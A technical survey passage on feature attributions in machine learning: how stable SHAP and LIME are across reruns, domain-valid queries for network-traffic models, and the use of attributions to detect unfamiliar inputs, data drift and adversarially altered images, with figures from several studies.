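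### How far attributions move between reruns

Hwang and colleagues use the term explanation multiplicity for cases where repeated runs of one method give substantially different explanations of the same case. They studied it on four datasets with five kinds of model, from single decision trees to neural networks. In one set of runs, they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explanation settings fixed. In another, they kept the trained model and drew new background data, usually 100 rows. Each set had five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for every input.

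To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated random variation in the size and ranking of attributions. For size, they randomly divided a total of 0.4 among the features, with most going to a leading group, and calculated the typical distance between two such divisions. For rankings, they slightly shuffled a common order. Each pair of features out of order multiplied a ranking's probability by 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the simulation. They used the lowest average distance across the simulations as the baseline.

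Almost no pair of runs differed in attribution size by more than the baseline. The top three features were much less stable. The table gives the results for FT-Transformer, a neural network, using a fixed model and random samples of 100 background rows.

| Dataset | People | Features | Comparisons above the top-three baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
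| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

The baselines are less informative than they seem. Replacing one feature in the top three is enough to exceed the ranking baseline, so the last column shows only how often the top three changed. The size baseline is very lenient. For Give Me Some Credit, the researchers' formula gives a baseline of about 0.125, while attributions from random backgrounds differed by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average from those computed with the full training set. Small changes can reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal.

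The reordering sometimes changed the top-ranked feature. This happened in 42.9% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, 5.9% on Diabetes and 4.4% on German Credit. Attributions for confident predictions were not reliably steadier than those for uncertain ones, and on Give Me Some Credit they were sometimes less steady.

More background data made the top three features more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons in which the top three changed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to zero with the whole training set. On German Credit, it stayed at about 9–13% for the neural networks under most sampling methods, even with the whole training set. A second source of randomness remained there because the software sampled only 1,024 of the dataset's 65,536 feature subsets, and the software's seed for this sampling did not control it properly.

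Replacing the random rows with cluster averages, a method known as K-means, made reruns agree much more closely, but the resulting attributions often disagreed with those from the full training set. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the comparisons with the full-data version exceeded the top-three baseline, compared with 6% for random rows. The disagreement is a serious problem for a bank that has to explain a decision. It may matter less for a detector, if the cluster averages preserve the differences the detector needs.

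Switching to conditional values doesn't remove the noise. In a small test on the Diabetes dataset, the leading feature differed in 5.2% of conditional comparisons and 7.1% of marginal ones for one neural network, and in 5.8% and 9.0% for another. Retraining the model also changes the attributions, and on the two smaller datasets it generally changed them more than redrawing the background did.

A linear model shows how much of this noise a detector can avoid. Its marginal attributions, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, depend on the background data only through the mean $\mu_i$. Estimating that mean from $K$ random rows gives the attribution a standard error of

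$$\frac{|\beta_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the feature's standard deviation. With a weight of 3, a standard deviation of 1 and 100 rows, the error is 0.3, and with 1,600 rows it is 0.075. If every input uses the same 100 rows, the error shifts all their attributions by the same amount and makes no difference to comparisons between them. If each input gets its own rows, the error becomes noise in the detector. In a nonlinear model the error can vary from input to input even with shared rows, so fixing the background makes the results repeatable without making them independent of which rows the analyst happened to draw.

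### Queries that break the rules of the domain

Filling in features independently can also break explicit rules. For example, filling in the TCP and UDP columns separately may produce a connection that uses both protocols at once. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call it domain blindness when a model's response to such an impossible input can change the attribution.

Their main theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of inputs that obey the declared rules. Let $Q_E(f,x;\omega)$ be the inputs on which attribution method $E$ queries model $f$ when explaining $x$ with random seed $\omega$. If two models $f$ and $g$ give the same responses to every query in $\mathcal V$, then

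$$Q_E(f,x;\omega)\subseteq\mathcal V\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E(f,x;\omega)=E(g,x;\omega)$$

If a method queries the model only on possible traffic, the model's behaviour on impossible traffic cannot affect the attribution. The proof compares runs of the method on two models that give the same outputs on possible traffic. Both runs start with the same query and get the same response, so their second queries are also the same, and so on until they produce the same attribution. For methods that use gradients, the two models' gradients must match as well as their outputs.

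The theorem also covers methods that sometimes break the rules. If both runs use the same random seed, the chance that the two attributions differ is at most the smaller of the two models' chances of receiving any rule-breaking query. The researchers did not measure how often this happened in their experiments.

The theorem offers protection against irrelevant differences between models, which is useful if a detector has to keep working after a software update that leaves the model's behaviour on valid traffic unchanged. Because it compares two models under the same seed, it does not guarantee that one model's attributions will stay the same when the seed changes. It also does not show that an attribution is correct.

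El-Mahmoud and colleagues then compared standard attribution methods with protocol-aware versions on four network traffic datasets: NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They used neural networks, random forests and XGBoost. Their protocol-aware version of LIME picks a protocol, draws the categorical features from training records with that protocol and adds random noise to the numerical ones. It then corrects any rule violations before querying the model.

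The repeatability score is the overlap between the top features from repeated runs, where 1 means identical sets. Standard LIME scored 1.0 in six of the twelve pairings of model and dataset, namely all three models on both UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. With the protocol-aware version, those six scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575.

Repeatability instead improved in all six of the other pairings, with their mean rising from 0.31 to 0.58. Following the rules therefore doesn't make LIME less repeatable in general, and the perfect scores may have come from the models' behaviour on unrealistic queries. The paper's results cannot confirm this, because the experiment changed the sampling and the repair together and the paper does not report its seeds or number of repeats. SHAP scored 1.0 in both versions because its settings were fixed, so this test did not capture the variation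 that Hwang and colleagues found by redrawing the background.

The choice of queries also changed how well LIME appeared to describe the models. The researchers replaced the top-ranked features with average values and measured whether larger attributions went with larger drops in the model's score. This correlation changed sign in five of the twelve pairings, including all four with a neural network. But replacing features with averages can break the rules, so the test shares a weakness with the methods it evaluates.

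The methods agreed with each other somewhat more in their protocol-aware versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.22. The extra work made them slower. LIME went from about 0.1 seconds per explanation to 1.7, and SHAP on XGBoost from 0.1 milliseconds to 2 seconds. The rules were also not fully enforced, because the researchers repaired individual queries only for LIME and Kernel SHAP. For the other methods they changed the background data, baseline or path, which does not guarantee that every query is valid.

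The audit also included attacks on the neural network. At one attack strength, a one-step attack fooled it on 63.7% of the inputs it had originally classified correctly, and repairing the altered records to obey the rules reduced this to 51.5%. For a stronger multi-step attack, the rate fell from 74.6% to 58.8%. The attacks did not take the repair into account, so these reductions provide little evidence of how well it would work against an informed attacker. El-Mahmoud and colleagues left adaptive attacks, which would search for harmful inputs that already obey the rules, to future work.

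### Measuring the noise before building a detector

Before testing a detector on bad inputs, its developer should measure how much its scores change when nothing about the input has changed. A detector cannot reliably resolve a difference smaller than that noise. Suppose a bad input raises an attribution by $\delta$ on average, ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and reruns add independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$. If everything follows a bell curve and both groups have the same spread, the AUC is

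$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma^2+s^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.02$, a noiseless detector has an AUC of 0.96. Rerun noise of 0.05 cuts it to 0.74. Averaging four independent runs halves the noise and brings the AUC back to 0.87, at four times the computing cost. If the bad input shifts the attribution by only 0.01, a single run with the same noise gives an AUC of 0.55, which is barely better than guessing.

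To measure the noise, the developer takes a few hundred ordinary inputs and explains each one at least five times, with new background rows and a new seed each time. The developer then runs the detector on every attribution and records how much the scores vary for a single input and how often an input crosses the threshold in only some of the runs. The noise has to be measured in the detector's own scores, because a detector that uses the top three features can be unstable even when one that uses the size of attributions is steady.

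Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a broader measure that covers small input changes, such as sensor noise, as well as retraining and gradual shifts in the data. They define drift, $\Delta$, as the average distance between the original attribution and the one after the change, and compute a reliability score as $1/(1+\Delta)$. The drift is useful here, but the score can be misleading because it depends on the units of the attribution. A drift of 0.05 gives a high score of 0.95, even though it is as large as the signal in the example above.

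Once the noise is acceptable, the developer should fix the settings and retest the detector after any later change. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The table adapts the relevant items to a detector and adds the domain rules.

| Setting | What to fix and record |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The model version, and whether the attributions explain a probability, log-odds or another score |
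| Features | Any grouping, such as treating all the protocol columns as one feature |
| Value function | Marginal or conditional, with the error of any extra model used to estimate it |
| Background data | The exact rows, their number and the method of choosing them |
| Sampling | The estimation method and the number of feature subsets |
| Seeds | Every random seed, with a test that it really controls the sampling |
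| Domain rules | The rules, the repair procedure and the share of queries that still break a rule |
| Rerun variation | The number of reruns, the spread of detector scores and the share of inputs whose flag changes |

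## Flagging inputs unlike the training data

A model can receive inputs unlike its training data even without an attacker, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company moves its traffic filter to another network. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A single-input check scores one case and is used to judge whether to trust that prediction, while a batch check compares many recent cases with older ones to detect whether the data as a whole have drifted.

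Flagging single inputs and detecting a shift across a batch differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve and its average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. A detector that scores single inputs by this feature has an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. But the averages of 10,000 old and 10,000 new inputs would differ by about seven standard errors, so a batch test would almost certainly detect the shift. Conversely, one bizarre input among 10,000 hardly changes the batch average, even if a single-input check would catch it easily.

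### Attribution-based confidence

Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), proposed a confidence score for single inputs that requires only the trained model. It disturbs the features to which the prediction is most sensitive and measures how often the prediction holds. For an input $x$ with attributions $A_j$ and an all-zero baseline, the steps are:

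1. Compute every feature's attribution for the predicted class.
2. Give each feature a probability in proportion to its attribution divided by its value:

$$P_j=\frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k|A_k/x_k|}$$

3. Make many variants of the input, resetting each feature to its baseline value with probability $P_j$.
4. Run the model on the variants. The confidence is the share that keep the original label.

With integrated gradients, $A_j/x_j$ is the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, so it measures sensitivity to the feature. The published algorithm includes no rule for features whose value is zero, such as black pixels, where the ratio becomes 0/0.

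Suppose a filter adds up four features with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1, and calls a connection malicious if the total exceeds 2.5. In a linear model the ratio $A_j/x_j$ is the weight, so the first feature is reset with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the verdict changes only if the first feature and at least one other are reset, and the confidence is 0.79. For (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), resetting the first feature is enough to change the verdict, and the confidence is 0.5.

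This calculation measures how fragile a prediction is without using the training data, and fragility is only a rough guide to how unfamiliar the input is. It could assign low confidence to familiar connections if a filter relies on TTL for all its ordinary traffic, and high confidence to a strange input if many features favour the same label.

Jha and colleagues tested the score on a model that classifies handwritten digits. Flagging every input with a confidence of 0.85 or lower would catch 81% of pictures of clothing and 74% of pictures of letters, but it would also flag 30% of ordinary digits, which is a lot of false alarms for an easy task. Attributions from DeepSHAP, a SHAP method for neural networks, gave slightly better results than integrated gradients, and plain gradients did worse than both.

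### GAIA and abnormal gradients

*GAIA* (2023) introduced two detectors that look for odd patterns in the gradients inside an image classifier. A convolutional network turns an image into many small grids of numbers, called channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. An attribution gradient measures how much a class's score would change if one number in a grid changed. *GAIA* found that many of these gradients are exactly zero for familiar images and that far fewer are zero for unfamiliar ones.

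Their GAIA-Z detector counts the nonzero gradients. It takes the score of the predicted class, computes its gradient for every cell in the chosen layers, and finds the share of nonzero gradients in each channel, $d_c$. The final score is

$$\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

With two channels, shares of 0.1 and 0.2 give a score of 0.22, and shares of 0.6 and 0.8 give a score of 1. The detector flags images that score above a threshold.

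GAIA-A uses the average gradient in each channel instead. It measures the channel's effect on the network's last feature grid, then divides by the square root of that grid's effect on the log-probabilities of all the classes together. The division helps because unfamiliar images shift the two quantities in opposite directions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the combined score missed 37% of unfamiliar images, compared with 57% and 67% for the two parts alone.

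GAIA-Z has limited theoretical support. The researchers prove that a feature gets no attribution if its gradient is always zero, but they only observed, and did not derive, that zeros are scarce on unfamiliar images. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) reports a related pattern: gradients point in consistent directions around familiar images and in conflicting ones around unfamiliar images. Neither pattern necessarily holds for every kind of network, and GAIA does worse on transformers, a newer design.

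GAIA's main results use FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. The name is confusing here because familiar images count as the positives, so a false positive is a missed detection. The other 5% of familiar images raise false alarms.

With GAIA-Z on a single network, ResNet34, FPR95 fell from 26.36% to 3.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.51% to 29.10% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The paper reports these as cuts of 23.10% and 45.41%, which are percentage points. The relative cuts are 88% and 61%. The table gives the average FPR95 (lower is better) for all the networks in the main comparison.

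| Familiar images | Network | Best earlier method | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 26.4% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-40 | 37.1% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 74.5% | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40 | 66.1% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet | BiT-S | 32.2% | 52.9% | 37.4% |

Some failures don't show in the averages. With CIFAR-100 and WideResNet-40, GAIA-Z missed 87% of images from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. Checking the model's top probability, which takes no extra computation, missed 77%.

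### How these detectors rank now

GAIA is no longer the best-performing detector. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared it with other detectors on six pairings of dataset and network in *GradPCA*. Their own method, which checks whether an input's gradient fits the pattern of gradients from training images, had the best average AUC. GAIA and similar methods came closer to the top on networks trained from scratch. On networks pretrained on a large general collection, the better detectors measured how far an input lay from the training data in the network's internal features. The researchers suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that GAIA relies on.

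Other recent rankings also favour detectors without attributions. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) lists eleven detectors that placed in the top two on at least one dataset in OpenOOD, a public benchmark. GAIA is not among them, though perhaps nobody submitted it. In a medical-imaging comparison from *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a detector that measures distance to the nearest training examples averaged an AUC of 0.98 on the harder unfamiliar scans. ReAct, the best of GAIA's earlier rivals on CIFAR-100 with ResNet34, averaged 0.70, so a good rank on small photographs is evidently a poor guide to performance on medical scans.

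Methods related to attributions have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how the output changes when the model's parameters, rather than its input features, are changed slightly. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, one version detected similar-looking unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the nearest-neighbour method. On very different images it scored slightly higher than nearest-neighbour, 0.94 compared with 0.93.

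Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, had more success with counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that get a different label. They score each input by its distance to its counterfactual and report an FPR95 of 13.8% on CIFAR-100. This is not directly comparable with GAIA's 29.1%, because they tested on four unfamiliar datasets and GAIA was tested on five.

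*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers 40 methods, including GAIA-A but not attribution-based confidence. The researchers trained classifiers on images without foreign objects and tested whether detectors would flag images that contained them. On photographs of skin lesions, which are reddish, a standard distance-based detector had a 31.5% higher AUC for red ink marks than for black ones. Most of the methods did worse when the object's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relied on. The gap persisted when the researchers recoloured the objects in the same photographs, so it didn't come from other differences between the images. A hospital that tests a detector on one kind of artefact can therefore get a badly misleading estimate of how well it detects another.

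### A detector that uses no attributions

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called MACS that uses a network's internal signals. At each of several layers, MACS compresses the signals, assigns them to clusters, and uses the training data to estimate which class those clusters suggest. It then compares the estimates from these layers with the typical estimates for the predicted class, and gives a low score if they match poorly.

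The tests used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and two networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer. The unfamiliar images were scenes and photographs of house numbers. Feature squeezing, one of the rival methods, applies simple filters to the image and measures how much the output changes. The table gives AUCs and the extra running time as a multiple of the model's prediction time.

| | Top probability | MACS | Feature squeezing |
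|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, scenes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| VGG16, house numbers | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Transformer, scenes | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Transformer, house numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Extra time, VGG16 | almost none | 2.8 | 290 |
| Extra time, transformer | almost none | 0.95 | 180 |

On these images, MACS did little better than the model's top probability. The evidence for it is stronger on corrupted images and on images altered to mislead the model. Capelli and colleagues cite attribution-based confidence but did not test it, so their results can't show whether MACS is better. Any attribution check should at least match the top probability, which requires no extra computation and already gives AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90.

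The experiments also show that a detector fitted to examples of unfamiliar inputs can fail on other kinds of unfamiliar input. One rival detector had a component trained to separate familiar images from known unfamiliar ones. On the transformer, its AUC for detecting scenes was 0.99 when the unfamiliar training examples were also scenes, but 0.03 when they were house numbers. An AUC of 0.03 means that, given a familiar image and a scene, it nearly always scored the familiar image as more suspicious.

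In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) found a similar problem across a range of fitted detectors. Developers usually validate such a detector on held-out images from the same unfamiliar dataset used to fit it. When Lee and Kang held out the entire dataset instead, most of the reported gain disappeared. GAIA and attribution-based confidence avoid this problem because they need no unfamiliar examples, although a user still needs ordinary inputs to set the threshold.

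### Detecting drift in a batch

Mougan and colleagues use the term explanation shift for a change in the distribution of attributions between old and new data. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for old cases that the model did not train on, and label them "old".
2. Compute attributions for the new batch, and label them "new".
3. Train a second model, the detector, on half of these attributions to tell old from new.
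4. Measure the detector's AUC on the other half.

An AUC of 0.5 means the detector found no difference. How far above 0.5 counts as drift depends on the batch size. With $n$ old and $n$ new cases in the test half, guessing produces AUCs with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. An AUC of 0.55 is within one standard error of guessing when $n$ is 50, but almost nine standard errors above it when $n$ is 5,000.

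An example shows how this test differs from a test on the inputs. Suppose a filter ignores TTL and outputs 0.1 times the packet count. The average packet count is 5, so a connection with 2 packets gets an attribution of 0.1 × (2 − 5) = −0.3 for packet count. The new batch has the same packet counts as the old one but much higher TTLs.

| | Old batch | New batch |
|---|---|---|
| Packet counts | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
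| TTLs | 62, 64, 61, 63 | 126, 128, 125, 127 |
| Packet-count attributions | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
| TTL attributions | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| AUC of a test on inputs | | 1 |
| AUC of a test on attributions | | 0.5 |

An input test can separate the batches perfectly with the rule "TTL above 100". The attribution test cannot separate them, because the two sets of attributions are identical. Mougan and colleagues got the same result in a simulation with 50,000 samples, where they shifted a feature that had no effect on the correct answer. The input test detected the shift, but tests on the attributions and the predictions did not.

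The lack of an alarm is welcome if only the TTL setting has changed. But if high packet counts used to mean an attack and now come from harmless backups, the filter will be wrong about the backups and the attribution test will still find nothing. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, or predict how much accuracy will fall. A team needs correct labels for some of the new cases to do either.

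Conditional attributions can still give a signal in such cases. Mougan and colleagues compared marginal and conditional attributions on four prediction tasks with US census data. The AUCs agreed to at least five decimal places, and the detector's coefficients were almost identical in size. This suggests the software produced nearly the same attributions both times, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter.

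### What the drift experiments found

Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with several simpler monitors. In one experiment, they gradually increased the correlation between two features whose product the model had learned to predict. In another, they trained an income model on records of white people, then added a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The table shows how closely each monitor's reading tracked the true amount of drift. A value of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. The second column is for a boosted decision tree model.

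| What the monitor compares | Changing correlation | Unseen group |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, using a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, using the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, using a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, using a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the first experiment, monitoring attributions worked far better than monitoring inputs, but monitoring predictions worked almost as well as monitoring attributions, because the average prediction rises with the correlation. A more flexible classifier than the logistic regression used could also have detected the change from the inputs. In the second experiment, testing each input feature separately worked as well as using attributions.

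These figures measure how steadily a monitor's output rises with the drift. They don't show how soon it would raise an alarm or how often the alarm would be false. The AUCs were modest. With an unseen group in the income data, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across 42 pairings of model and detector. A detector with such an AUC would be useless for checking single inputs, but a batch of several thousand people could still provide clear evidence of drift.

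The signal also depends on the model. Decision trees one or two levels deep showed almost no explanation shift, while more complex models showed more. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and tested them on data from several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. For a model predicting income, the shift was smallest in California and largest in Puerto Rico, where it came mainly from the attributions for place of birth. For a model predicting long commutes, the shift was largest in Kansas. An input monitor that doesn't use the model can't make this distinction between tasks.

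### When attributions are worth their cost

For single inputs, the case for attributions is weak. The model's top probability requires no extra computation, and distance-based detectors do well on recent image benchmarks. Attribution-based confidence requires computing an attribution and then running the model on every variant of the input. GAIA needs less computation, and the supplement to *GAIA* reports that computing gradients takes most of the method's running time. SHAP with a general-purpose estimator can be far slower. Most of this evidence comes from images, however, so a team with a traffic filter should run its own comparison.

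Attributions are more useful for working out why a batch has drifted. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) applies Shapley values to changes in the data instead of the features of one input. It attributes the change in a model's average prediction to changes in proportions, such as the share of loan applicants who have a job. For each set of proportions, it computes what the average prediction would be if only those proportions had moved to their new values. The Shapley formula then divides the total change among the proportions.

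In one test, a random forest's average predicted rate of breast-cancer malignancy fell by 25 percentage points between an early batch of cases and later ones. SHAPSHIFT took 1.13 seconds to trace most of the fall to a larger share of cases with a low score for normal nucleoli, a feature of the cell nucleus. A hospital could then check whether its patients had changed or whether someone had started recording that feature differently.

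Predictions and inputs are already available, so it makes sense to monitor them continuously and compute attributions on a sample when one of these monitors raises an alarm. Monitoring attributions continuously makes more sense when a model has many features it barely uses, because an input monitor would then raise frequent alarms about changes that don't affect the predictions.

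## Flagging inputs altered to mislead the model

An attacker alters an input to produce a wrong prediction, whereas a new hospital scanner changes images in ways that don't depend on the model. The attacker usually keeps the change small so that nobody notices. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs can miss it because the altered input may still lie close to the training data. Attribution checks are used in the hope that the change will be visible in how the model reached its prediction.

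### Why a small change might leave a trace

Suppose a model tells cars from cats by taking a weighted sum of 101 features, and a positive total means "car". The first feature has a weight of 3 and equals 1 for cars and −1 for cats. The other 100 are faint patterns. Each has a weight of 0.1 and varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. An attacker takes a car whose faint features are all zero and lowers every feature by 0.25.

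| Attribution | Ordinary car | Ordinary cat | Altered car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 3 | −3 | 2.25 |
| One faint feature, typical size | 0.025 either way | 0.025 either way | −0.025 |
| All faint features together | 0, give or take 0.25 | 0, give or take 0.25 | −2.5 |
| Model's output | about 3 | about −3 | −0.25 |

The model labels the altered car "cat" although its strongest feature still points to "car". Each faint feature's attribution is normal on its own, but all 100 point the same way, so their sum is ten standard deviations from its normal value. In a linear model, the same test would work on the inputs themselves. In a neural network, the faint patterns are spread across many pixels and nobody has a list of them, so attributions might make the imbalance easier to find.

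The altered car's output is also unusually close to zero, so a check on the model's confidence might flag it without attributions. An attacker who wants a more confident "cat" has to push the faint features further, which makes their sum stand out even more. Real networks may not behave this way. But for a classifier that takes a vote over random subsets of the features, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves that if the label changes, at least a certain number of the altered features must rank near the top.

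For other models the question is empirical, and researchers mostly test it with a few standard attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker can see | What the attacker seeks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The model's gradients | A wrong label from a single step of fixed size |
| PGD, BIM and MIM | The model's gradients | A wrong label from many small steps within a size limit |
| C&W and DeepFool | The model's gradients | A wrong label with as small a change as possible |
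| JSMA | The model's gradients | A wrong label from changing few features |
| ZOO and Square Attack | The model's output scores | A wrong label within a size limit |
| Boundary and HopSkipJump | Only the model's labels | A wrong label with a small change |

All of these attacks are designed to change the classifier's label, so an attacker who uses them unmodified is at the zero-knowledge level for an attribution check.

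### Training a detector on SHAP signatures

The most direct design is to show a second model plenty of ordinary and altered inputs and let it learn the difference. Fidel and colleagues did this for images in four steps:

1. Attack the image classifier with many methods and settings, and keep the altered images that receive the label the attack aimed for.
2. Compute SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer, with one value for each pairing of a neuron and a class.
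3. Join these values into a single list, the image's signature.
4. Train a small neural network to tell the signatures of altered images from those of ordinary ones.

They used the last hidden layer instead of the pixels because its neurons respond to high-level features of the image. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so each signature has 640 numbers. Their classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 128 neurons in that layer, so each signature has 1,280 numbers.

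In one example, the signatures of ordinary cars had five distinctive rows. After an attack made the classifier call a car a cat, the car's signature contained two of those rows and part of a pattern typical of cats, which is the kind of mixture the researchers expected. They suggest that the surviving rows are robust car features, but they call this speculation.

The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. It was also tested on unfamiliar attacks, by leaving out of training one combination of attack method and measure of the change's size at a time, then testing on that combination. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973. This is encouraging, though some of the unfamiliar attacks closely resembled attacks in the training set, because the same method could appear there with a different size measure.

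It is less clear that the detector works because of SHAP. The network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. If the SHAP values explain those scores, the linear formula applies, and each value is a weight times a neuron's deviation from its mean. The 640 numbers would then contain no more information than the 64 neuron activations. A detector trained on the activations would have shown whether the rescaling helps, but Fidel and colleagues didn't test one.

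They tested the detector against attackers with full access to the classifier and attackers who could only query it, but none of them knew about the detector. They left attacks tailored to the detector for future work, noting that these would take some effort to design because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

### Measuring the spread of leave-one-out scores

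A simpler design reduces the whole attribution to one number. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, set each pixel value to zero in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell:

$$\phi_i=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $c$ is the class the model predicts for $x$, and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ set to zero. These scores were more widely spread on altered images. The researchers suspect that attacks push images into unstable regions, where masking almost any pixel changes the output noticeably.

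They measured the spread of the scores with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose an ordinary image with five pixels has scores of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.30. Those percentiles are −0.01 and 0.01, so the range is 0.02, and the single large score doesn't affect it. An altered image with scores of −0.20, −0.10, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 has a range of 0.25. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the second image and pass the first.

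This works best if the altered image lies near the boundary between two classes. When an attack pushes an image far past the boundary, the prediction becomes confident and masking one pixel matters less. The researchers found that the one-number version struggled with such images, so they added scores for neurons in the middle layers, where they expected some uncertainty to remain. The extended version, ML-LOO, works as follows:

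1. Mask each pixel value in turn and record the change in every chosen neuron as well as in the output.
2. Compute the interquartile range of the changes for each neuron.
3. Combine these ranges with a logistic regression trained on ordinary and altered images.

The method uses the same masked images for every neuron, so the extra layers need no further runs of the model. Checking one CIFAR-10 image still takes about 3,000 runs, because the image has 3,072 pixel values. Unlike the simple threshold, the logistic regression also requires examples of attacks.

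The table shows the share of altered images that ML-LOO caught at a 1% false positive rate after training on the same attack.

| Images and network | C&W | PGD | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86% | 96% | 82% | 46% | 89% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 33% | 99% | 99% | 12% | 24% | 31% |
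| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33% | 94% | 99% | 42% | 41% | 49% |

The detector's performance looks much more uniform across attacks when measured by AUC. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, the AUC was at least 0.96 for all six attacks, including the one where the detector caught only 12% of altered images. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, the AUC for C&W was 0.958, but the detector caught 7% of altered images at a false positive rate of 1% and 66% at 5%. Fidel and colleagues' similar AUCs could also hide large differences between attacks.

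ML-LOO's detection rate also depends on which attacks it was trained on. After training only on C&W images from CIFAR-10 with ResNet, it caught 82% of Boundary images and 72% of DeepFool images at the 1% rate. But it caught only 21% of PGD images and 4% of FGSM images, compared with 96% and 82% when it was trained on those attacks. FGSM is the simplest of the six attacks, so a defender can't assume that training on a sophisticated attack covers simpler ones.

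Detection also depends on the strength of the attack. Yang and colleagues trained a version of their detector on C&W images with a mixture of confidence levels. It had an AUC of 0.988 on high-confidence images but only 0.711 on low-confidence ones. They had added the middle layers to handle high-confidence images, which seems to have worked, but the mixed training left the detector weak on images that barely cross the decision boundary.

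None of the six attacks in these tests was designed to evade the detector. The researchers note that an attacker could simultaneously fool a classifier and a second neural network trained on its attributions. They raise this as a weakness of an earlier detector and did not test such an attack on ML-LOO.

### Learning what normal attributions look like

Both of these trained detectors need examples of attacks, but an autoencoder check like the one Sharma and colleagues built learns only from ordinary attributions. In *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, Ko and Lim (2021) applied this design to a classifier for handwritten digits. Their attributions were the gradients of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel.

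The detector uses a separate autoencoder for each digit, trained on the gradients of the training images that the classifier assigned to that digit. Each autoencoder compresses an image's 784 gradient values to 64 and then reconstructs them. If the classifier labels an altered 4 as a 9, the detector sends the image's gradients to the autoencoder for 9s, which was trained only on unaltered images that the classifier labeled 9.

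When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, the detector's average AUC across the ten digits was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for both PGD and MIM. The averages were somewhat lower for smaller changes but stayed above 0.95. The detector saw no attacks in training, which is an advantage over ML-LOO. But MNIST is an easy test, and the method may not carry over to photographs. The attackers had the classifier's parameters and its training and test images, but they attacked only the classifier, not the detector.

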